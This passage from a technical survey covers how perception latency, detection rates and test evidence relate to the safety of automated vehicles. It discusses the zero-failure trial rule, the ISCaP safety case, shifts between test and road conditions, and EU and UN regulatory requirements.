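| BEVFusion (camera and lidar) | 68.4 | 49.2 (119 ms) | 68.0 (20 ms) |
| TransFusion-L (lidar only) | 64.3 | 53.6 (80 ms) | 64.3 (9 ms) |

The more accurate detector does worse with standard software because it is slower, but it does better with optimized software, so neither detector is better in general. More input data can also hurt performance. Giving another detector nine merged lidar frames instead of one raised its usual score from 46.7 to 56.3, but once the delay was counted, it did best with three.

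It is less clear how far this score reflects safe driving. In the same study, a planner received the true positions of all objects with an artificial delay. Its driving score fell only from 0.928 to 0.927 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, and to 0.898 with 500 milliseconds. Placing nearby objects 0.6 metres too far away, the dangerous direction, lowered the score more than half a second of delay did, to 0.858, while placing them 0.6 metres too near raised it slightly. However, a driving score averaged over many scenes can hide the few in which the car has to brake at the last moment.

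In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network...*, Weng and Yun (2026) found that delay impaired driving far more. Their network steers a simulated car directly from camera images. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed nearly all its routes and collided in at most 25% of runs. Collisions rose sharply at 150 milliseconds, and at 200 milliseconds the car collided in 83% to 100% of runs.

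Longer stopping distances cannot explain this, since 200 milliseconds add only 2.8 metres at 50 km/h. The more likely reason is that this car also steers by the delayed images, whereas in the other study only the planner's information about other objects was late. Weng and Yun also set the interval between commands equal to the delay, so the car with the longest delay corrected its course only five times a second. Their sharp limit applies to the whole control loop, so an object detector whose results arrive 150 milliseconds late would not necessarily cause the same failures.

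They also let the network change its image resolution during the drive, using a lower, faster resolution on most of the route and full resolution within five metres of a traffic light. In one setting, this led to 15 red-light violations and no collisions, compared with 42 violations when the network always used the lower resolution. A car could do the same for crosswalks, whose positions are on its map, but it would have to switch much earlier because five metres is far too late to begin looking for pedestrians.

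Processing fewer frames is another way to save computing time. *Suraksha* (Zhao, Hari and colleagues, 2021) varied the accuracy and frame rate of an industrial driving system in simulated situations of different difficulty. Harder situations needed better perception, but even there the system tolerated up to 10% noise and delay. *Zhuyi* (2022) reports that ten frames a second were enough in those tests with one camera. Trying every combination of frame rates would take too long with several cameras, so *Zhuyi* continuously estimates the lowest safe rate from the current situation. In its tests, the car stayed safe while processing at most 36% as many frames as a system running at 30 frames a second, or about 11 a second.

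These results apply to the tested situations and should not be used as a general minimum. In the braking example at 50 km/h, lowering the frame rate from ten to five frames a second raises the required detection rate from 41% to 65%. Raising the frame rate from ten to 30 lowers the requirement to 16% in theory, but images taken a thirtieth of a second apart are so similar that the detector will often make the same mistake in all of them.

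### How many controllers tolerate late data

Late perception also reduces the choice of controllers. Damera and colleagues measured this by testing 288 simple controllers on their simulated warehouse robot, each with different limits on the age of the perception data. The controllers adjust the robot's planned movements when people are near. In these tests, the other components performed as badly as their contracts allowed.

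| Maximum age of the data | Controllers that keep the system safe and reach the dock | Controllers that the derived requirement admits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 s | 24 | 12 |
| 0.40 s | 24 | 12 |
| 0.80 s | 12 | 0 |

Lowering the limit on data age below the original 0.40 seconds did not change the number of suitable controllers, so a faster detector would not have helped with these controllers. Doubling the limit to 0.80 seconds ruled out half of the suitable ones.

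The derived requirement is stricter than the robot needs. The exact quotient admitted all the suitable controllers and no others, but it uses the true distance from the worker, which a controller can't observe. Damera and colleagues therefore applied their safety margin to the reported distance instead. With data 0.80 seconds old, that margin grows from 1.64 to 2.44 metres at the robot's top speed, although the worker starts only 1.5 metres from the route. An engineer relying on this requirement would conclude that perception was too slow for any of the controllers, when 12 would have worked.

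The counts depend on which controllers are in the set. Twelve of the 288 tolerate such old data, but that share can't be generalized to all possible controllers, and a controller outside the set might tolerate even older data. The robot is also much slower than a car. The comparison is still useful because it separates two easily confused groups, the controllers that late data makes unsafe and those that an engineer rejects because the derived requirement is too cautious.

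### Which part to fix first

Most of the methods for deriving requirements fix the controller first and then calculate how well the detector must perform. This gives the detector team a clear target, but the target may be impossible to meet, as at 100 km/h in the braking example, or stricter than necessary. The target also depends on every choice in the controller's design, as the warehouse limits of 0.40 seconds and 0.30 metres did.

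The alternative is to measure the detector first and choose a controller that is safe with it. The thesis chapter names this as future work for the crosswalk model. In the braking example it only takes a short calculation to find the highest speed at which each detector meets the target of one miss in a million, if one detection is enough and misses are independent:

| Detection rate per frame | Visible from | Highest speed |
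|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 m | 61 km/h |
| 90% | 60 m | 76 km/h |
| 99% | 60 m | 81 km/h |
| 99.9% | 60 m | 83 km/h |
| 90% | 70 m | 83 km/h |

Raising the detection rate from 60% to 90% allows the car to drive 15 km/h faster. Raising it from 90% to 99.9% adds only another 7 km/h, the same gain as ten extra metres of range. A requirement for a fixed speed gives only the rate needed at that speed, so it does not show this. Calculating the allowed speed from the detector's performance also makes it easier to adapt to bad conditions. If darkness halves the range of the 60% detector to 30 metres, the car can stay within the target by slowing to 37 km/h, provided that it detects the change.

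This approach can produce a car that is safe but too slow to be useful. It also makes the controller depend on measured error rates, which change with every new version of the detector and may be wrong for roads that the test data didn't cover.

Designers could avoid some of these problems by designing both parts together, looking for the combination of speed, braking rule, detector and computer that meets the safety target with the least money and travel time. Tanaka and colleagues do this for the detector and its computer. By their estimate for ten vehicles, optimized software on a cheaper processor would cost $50,000 and score 55.0, while standard software on a more expensive one would cost $60,000 and score 46.7. They don't vary the planner, so the best choice might be different for a car that drives more slowly.

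In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) take the rest of the system into account when training the detector. They estimate how much each perception error increases the risk of a collision, penalize riskier errors more heavily, and generate more training data for situations where errors are most dangerous. For an aircraft that uses a camera to avoid other aircraft, this reduced collision risk by 37% compared with ordinary training. The method adapts the detector to the controller, but a full joint design would also change the controller.

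The more closely a detector and planner are fitted to each other, the less freedom the teams have to change either one. A detector trained to avoid the errors that are dangerous at 50 km/h may make different errors that only matter at 80 km/h. Developers can reduce this dependence by agreeing on a few shared limits, such as the highest approach speed, the longest reaction time and the weakest braking. They can compare different values while both designs can still change, then derive the detector's requirement from the values they choose. If a later planner violates any of these limits, they have to derive the requirement again.

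## Testing whether a detector meets its requirement

Once engineers have derived a limit, the detector team has to show that its detector stays within it. This takes a few dozen encounters for some of the limits derived so far and millions for others.

### How many trials a limit needs

Suppose a detector fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. It then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If this probability is at most 5%, a clean record shows with 95% confidence that the true failure probability is below p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

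n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 20 is about 3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The rule also works for hourly rates, with hours in place of trials.

| Limit | Evidence needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Detection rate of 0.957 (crosswalk contract at d = 1) | About 70 encounters |
| One complete miss per million encounters | 3 million encounters |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour (motorway budget) | 600,000 hours |
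| 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour (the EU's indicative figure) | 30 million hours |

A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would log 600,000 hours in two months and 30 million in a little over eight years. If each car meets a pedestrian every half hour, the fleet would need five months to record three million encounters. Someone must also check whether the car failed to detect the pedestrian in each encounter.

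A detector that only just meets the limit will fail this test 95% of the time. One with half the permitted failure rate will pass 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it will pass 74% of the time. A team can instead allow some failures and test for longer. The test takes about 4.7/p trials if one failure is allowed and 7.8/p if three are allowed, which is 1.6 million hours for the motorway limit.

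The team has to choose the number of permitted failures before testing starts. If it keeps changing the detector and repeating the test until a version passes, the 95% confidence no longer holds. If ten versions all fail at exactly the permitted rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass the test.

The trials also have to be independent, so the 70 encounters must involve different pedestrians. Seventy frames of one pedestrian provide very little evidence of how well the detector will detect another. If each pedestrian appears in m frames and the results for the same pedestrian have a correlation of ρ, then n frames are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. The PointPillars results at 11 to 20 metres cover 8,222 pedestrian labels, one per person per scan. If each person appeared in 20 scans and ρ were 0.5, these would be equivalent to only 783 independent sightings.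 The 95% interval for the detection rate would then be 63% to 70%, instead of 65% to 67%.

### What counts as a correct detection

A tester also needs a rule for deciding what counts as a failure. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) lists the choices that such a rule involves. Many of these choices can affect the measured miss rate even when the detector stays the same.

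The test has to match each reported object to a labelled one. The nuScenes tracking benchmark uses the distance between the centres of the two boxes, often with a threshold of 2 metres. The KITTI benchmark uses intersection over union, the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, often with a threshold of 0.5. For a pedestrian whose box is 0.6 metres square when seen from above, a threshold of 0.5 allows a sideways error of 0.2 metres, a tenth of the centre-distance threshold.

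Either threshold may differ from the derived requirement. For example, Salay and colleagues quote a requirement from earlier research that a detector locate pedestrians at a crossing to within 50 centimetres. A detector could pass the 2-metre test but violate this requirement, or fail the overlap test but satisfy it.

Hoss gives the example of a system that detects only the rear end of a truck. Suppose the truck is 12 metres long and the reported box covers its last 4 metres. The centres of the reported and labelled boxes are 4 metres apart and the overlap is one third, so under either threshold the tester records both a miss and a false alarm. But a car driving behind the truck mainly needs the position of the truck's rear end, which the detector reported correctly. Conversely, a report can match the label in position and still be dangerous because the reported speed is wrong.

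The source of the labels also affects which misses are counted. Labels made from drone footage can include a cyclist hidden behind a truck from every sensor on the car. The tester should count that cyclist as a miss if the requirement covers the sensors, but not if it covers only the software. Labels made from the car's own sensor data omit any pedestrian who left no trace in that data, so the test can't count that pedestrian as a miss.

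When the permitted miss rate is very low, the labels have to be more reliable than the detector. If the labeller and the detector both overlook the pedestrian in one of every 100,000 encounters, a test of three million encounters will contain about 30 uncounted misses, and the detector may pass with none recorded. Small alignment errors also matter. A one-degree error in the reference sensor's orientation shifts an object 60 metres away by about a metre, half the 2-metre threshold.

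The rule also has to account for when detections occur. In the braking example at 50 km/h, the car has 26 frames in which to detect a pedestrian. A detector that finds the pedestrian only in the last six has a detection rate of 23% if the tester counts frames and 100% if the tester counts pedestrians. If the car needs six detections before it brakes, this detector succeeds with no frames to spare. For a limit derived from stopping distance, the tester should therefore count encounters in which the car confirmed the pedestrian before the last safe point.

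### From frame errors to a crash rate

A confidence interval for the detector does not yet show that the vehicle is safe. Salay and colleagues connect the two with a template called ISCaP, short for Integration Safety Case for Perception. It breaks a claim about crashes down into claims that a detector team can test:

1. The top claim limits the probability that perception errors cause a crash in any one state, where a state is a snapshot of the drive taken at the detector's frame rate.
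2. The engineer divides this limit among hazardous situations, each with the pattern of errors that could cause a crash in it. A remainder covers whatever the list leaves out.
3. For each situation, the engineer uses the three factors from the earlier crash budget (the frequency of the situation, of the error pattern and of a resulting crash), and splits the limit on the error pattern by conditions such as rain or crowding.
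4. A formula, called the linking expression, gives the probability of the pattern in terms of the error rate per frame.
5. The detector team measures that error rate on labelled frames from the same situation and condition.

Steps 2 to 4 rely on the rules of probability, so experiments and judgement are used only for the individual limits. A separate claim must establish that any perception errors that cause a crash in the situation also produce the listed pattern.

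Salay and colleagues suggest that the remainder could be based on the 0.6% of reported light-vehicle crashes in the United States that a list of pre-crash scenarios does not account for. They note that this assumes data on crashes by human drivers also apply to automated cars.

Their case study is the approach to a stopped vehicle described earlier, in which 14 missed frames count as a crash. They use the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for the miss rate per frame:

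m + 2.58 × √(m(1 − m)/N),

where m is the measured rate and N is the number of frames. Using the upper end is cautious because a higher miss rate can only make 14 misses more likely. The table compares the resulting crash probabilities with those that the measured rates would give in the same binomial formula.

| Scenes | Frames | Measured miss rate | Upper limit | Crash probability at measured rate | Crash probability at upper limit |
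|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Allowing for sampling error raises the estimated crash probability by a factor of 19 in ordinary scenes and about 20,000 in crowded ones. In crowded scenes, more test data would help more than a better detector. If the team had tested 1,479 crowded frames and found the same 4.5% miss rate, the crash probability at the upper limit would be about 800 times lower.

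Salay and colleagues convert the combined probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per state by assuming one such approach every 500 metres. A state lasts a tenth of a second, so this equals 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 126 hours. The per-state figure therefore can't be compared directly with the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The hourly rate is an upper limit built on cautious assumptions, such as a stopped vehicle at every intersection, so the true rate is probably much lower. But the limit is far too high to show that a system meets a target of one severe collision in a million hours.

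Even this limit is too low for crowded scenes, because the interval formula is unreliable with only three misses in the sample. An exact Clopper–Pearson interval reaches 15.4% instead of 11%, which raises the crash probability in crowded scenes to 3.7% and the overall limit to roughly one crash every eight hours.

The template needs only 1,479 frames because the linking expression assumes that misses are independent. Demonstrating a crash probability of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ directly with the zero-failure rule would take about 260,000 approaches. For unusual cars, where the assumption fails, Salay and colleagues propose a separate linking expression. To use it, a team would need enough examples of unusual cars to measure how persistently its detector misses them.

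Combining several measurements also lowers the overall confidence. The case study uses three measured proportions with 99% intervals, so all three intervals are correct with a confidence of at least 97%. With 20 distance bands, each band needs 99.75% confidence to keep the overall confidence at 95% or higher. The zero-failure test then requires 6/p trials per band instead of 3/p, or 40 times as many trials in total as a single test at 95% confidence.

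After retraining a detector, developers using ISCaP need to redo only the frame-level measurements and can keep the same situations, linking expressions and test data. But if they use those data to choose between versions, the chosen version's score will tend to overestimate its performance, for the same reason as with repeated zero-failure tests.

### When the road differs from the test data

These calculations assume that the test data are a representative sample of what the car will encounter. In the ISCaP case study this is true almost by definition, because Salay and colleagues defined the operational design domain as the conditions in the KITTI recordings, which were summer daytime driving in clear weather in a small German city. A company usually has to choose where its cars will drive first and then collect data to match.

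A mismatch between test and road conditions can invalidate even a very large test. Suppose a detector completely misses one pedestrian in ten million by day and one in 100,000 at night. If 1% of the test encounters take place at night, the average is one miss in five million, well within a limit of one in a million. The detector would have a better than even chance of completing three million test encounters without a miss. If 20% of encounters on the road take place at night, the average rises to about one in 480,000, twice the limit.

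Testing day and night separately would reveal this problem, but a difference that nobody thought to test can cause the same problem. Developers therefore continue to collect evidence after launch. Schubert and colleagues describe safety performance indicators, measurable quantities that developers attach to claims in a safety case to check whether the claims' assumptions still hold. Because a car cannot measure its own miss rate, the indicators for a detector have to be indirect.

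One possible indicator for the braking example is how often a pedestrian in plain view first appears in the world model less than 23 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Developers can count these late detections from the fleet's logs without human labels. Pedestrians the detector never reports leave no entry in the log, so a low count does not prove that complete misses are rare. Developers would have to look for those separately, for instance by running a slower, more accurate detector on stored sensor data.

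Monitoring for faults is not enough either. Schubert and colleagues mention that Zoox, a robotaxi company, has a "robot monitor" that assesses the health of the vehicle's hardware and software. Such a monitor can find a failed camera, but a detector may miss a pedestrian in a dark coat without any hardware or software fault.

### What standards and regulators require

Under ISO 21448, developers show that the remaining risk is acceptable. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, Qualcomm, 2026) describes how they do this. The developer chooses an acceptance principle, for example that the automated function must be at least as safe as what it replaces, or that its benefits must outweigh any new risks. The developer then breaks this principle down into measurable validation targets for each class of scenario.

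ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, adds requirements for the AI itself. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, developers have to link each safety requirement on the AI to requirements on its data, and test the AI on its own and as part of the larger system. They also have to monitor it in operation and approve it again after any modification. In this account, developers have to supply the numbers themselves, since the standards prescribe only the process.

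The paper's own example, a module that decides whether the car is inside its operational design domain, shows how hard it is to choose those numbers well. The module must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications per second, it makes 180,000 in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The ten-hour limit is 1,800 times as strict, which makes the accuracy requirement redundant. Teams can avoid such redundancy by converting all their limits to the same unit before testing.

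European law also leaves the manufacturer to set the detector's numerical requirements. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a driverless vehicle to detect and respond to relevant objects, including pedestrians, wheelchair users and lost cargo. It lists false and missed detections among the shortcomings that can make a fault-free system unsafe. The manufacturer must derive validation targets from its acceptance criteria and report the uncertainty of its results. Neither the performance requirements nor the traffic scenarios in the 2022 text include a minimum detection rate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026.

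The regulation's scenarios do imply when a detector has to respond. For example, if a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. With the reaction time and braking of the earlier example, a car at 50 km/h would have to detect that pedestrian about 17 metres away. The regulation doesn't specify how often the detector may fail to do this, and track tests provide little evidence of how often it does. Ten successful runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the vehicle fails in less than 26% of such runs.

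The UN vehicle forum adopted a regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026, but it is not yet in force. According to a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), it will become binding unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object by the end of January 2027. A parallel Global Technical Regulation covers countries with other approval systems. As summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it requires tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, as well as a safety case and monitoring after launch.

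Law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft Global Technical Regulation does not prescribe a single performance metric. The accompanying draft guidance explains the requirements without adding new ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so it cannot set a mandatory detection rate either.

National rules may be more specific than the draft. China's representative told the UN working party that China's regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft, including on how it could relate to future US rules.

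### If the car has no separate detector

Testing a detector means comparing the objects it lists with those actually present. An end-to-end network may not produce such a list, and without one, a limit on missed pedestrians cannot be applied.

Developers can train the network to output a list of the objects it finds as well as a path. InterFuser, the driving system on which Goyal and colleagues tested their perception contracts, produces a map of surrounding objects, and a separate controller uses that map to keep the car's actions safe. A limit on missed objects can apply to this map. Without such a controller, the network may not use its object list to plan the path. It could list a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path through them, so a tester would also have to check that the path changes in response to the pedestrian.

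A vehicle can also keep a conventional detector and emergency brake as a separate safety channel that can override the network. The derived limit then applies to the channel's detector. Suppose the network fails to brake for one pedestrian in 1,000, and the vehicle is allowed to hit at most one in a million. The channel can then fail in at most one in 1,000 of the encounters in which the network fails. Demonstrating this takes 3,000 such encounters without the channel failing, and collecting them on the road would take about three million pedestrian encounters. Testing the channel on ordinary pedestrians would be much quicker, but it would show that the channel meets this limit only if the two systems fail independently.

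Developers can also test the whole vehicle and count collisions, as Weng and Yun did in simulation for a network that steers directly from camera images. This suits the European regulation, which defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together perform the driving task. The duty to detect and respond applies to the complete system, although the manufacturer must also describe the system's functional architecture.

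Whole-vehicle testing avoids the assumptions needed to link errors in individual frames to crashes, but it requires far more driving. Showing that the vehicle hits fewer than one pedestrian in a million takes three million encounters without a collision. If developers retrain the network, those encounters are evidence about the old version, and there is no unchanged planner or tracker whose test results they could reuse. Simulation can supply many of the encounters if the network responds to simulated images as it does to real ones.
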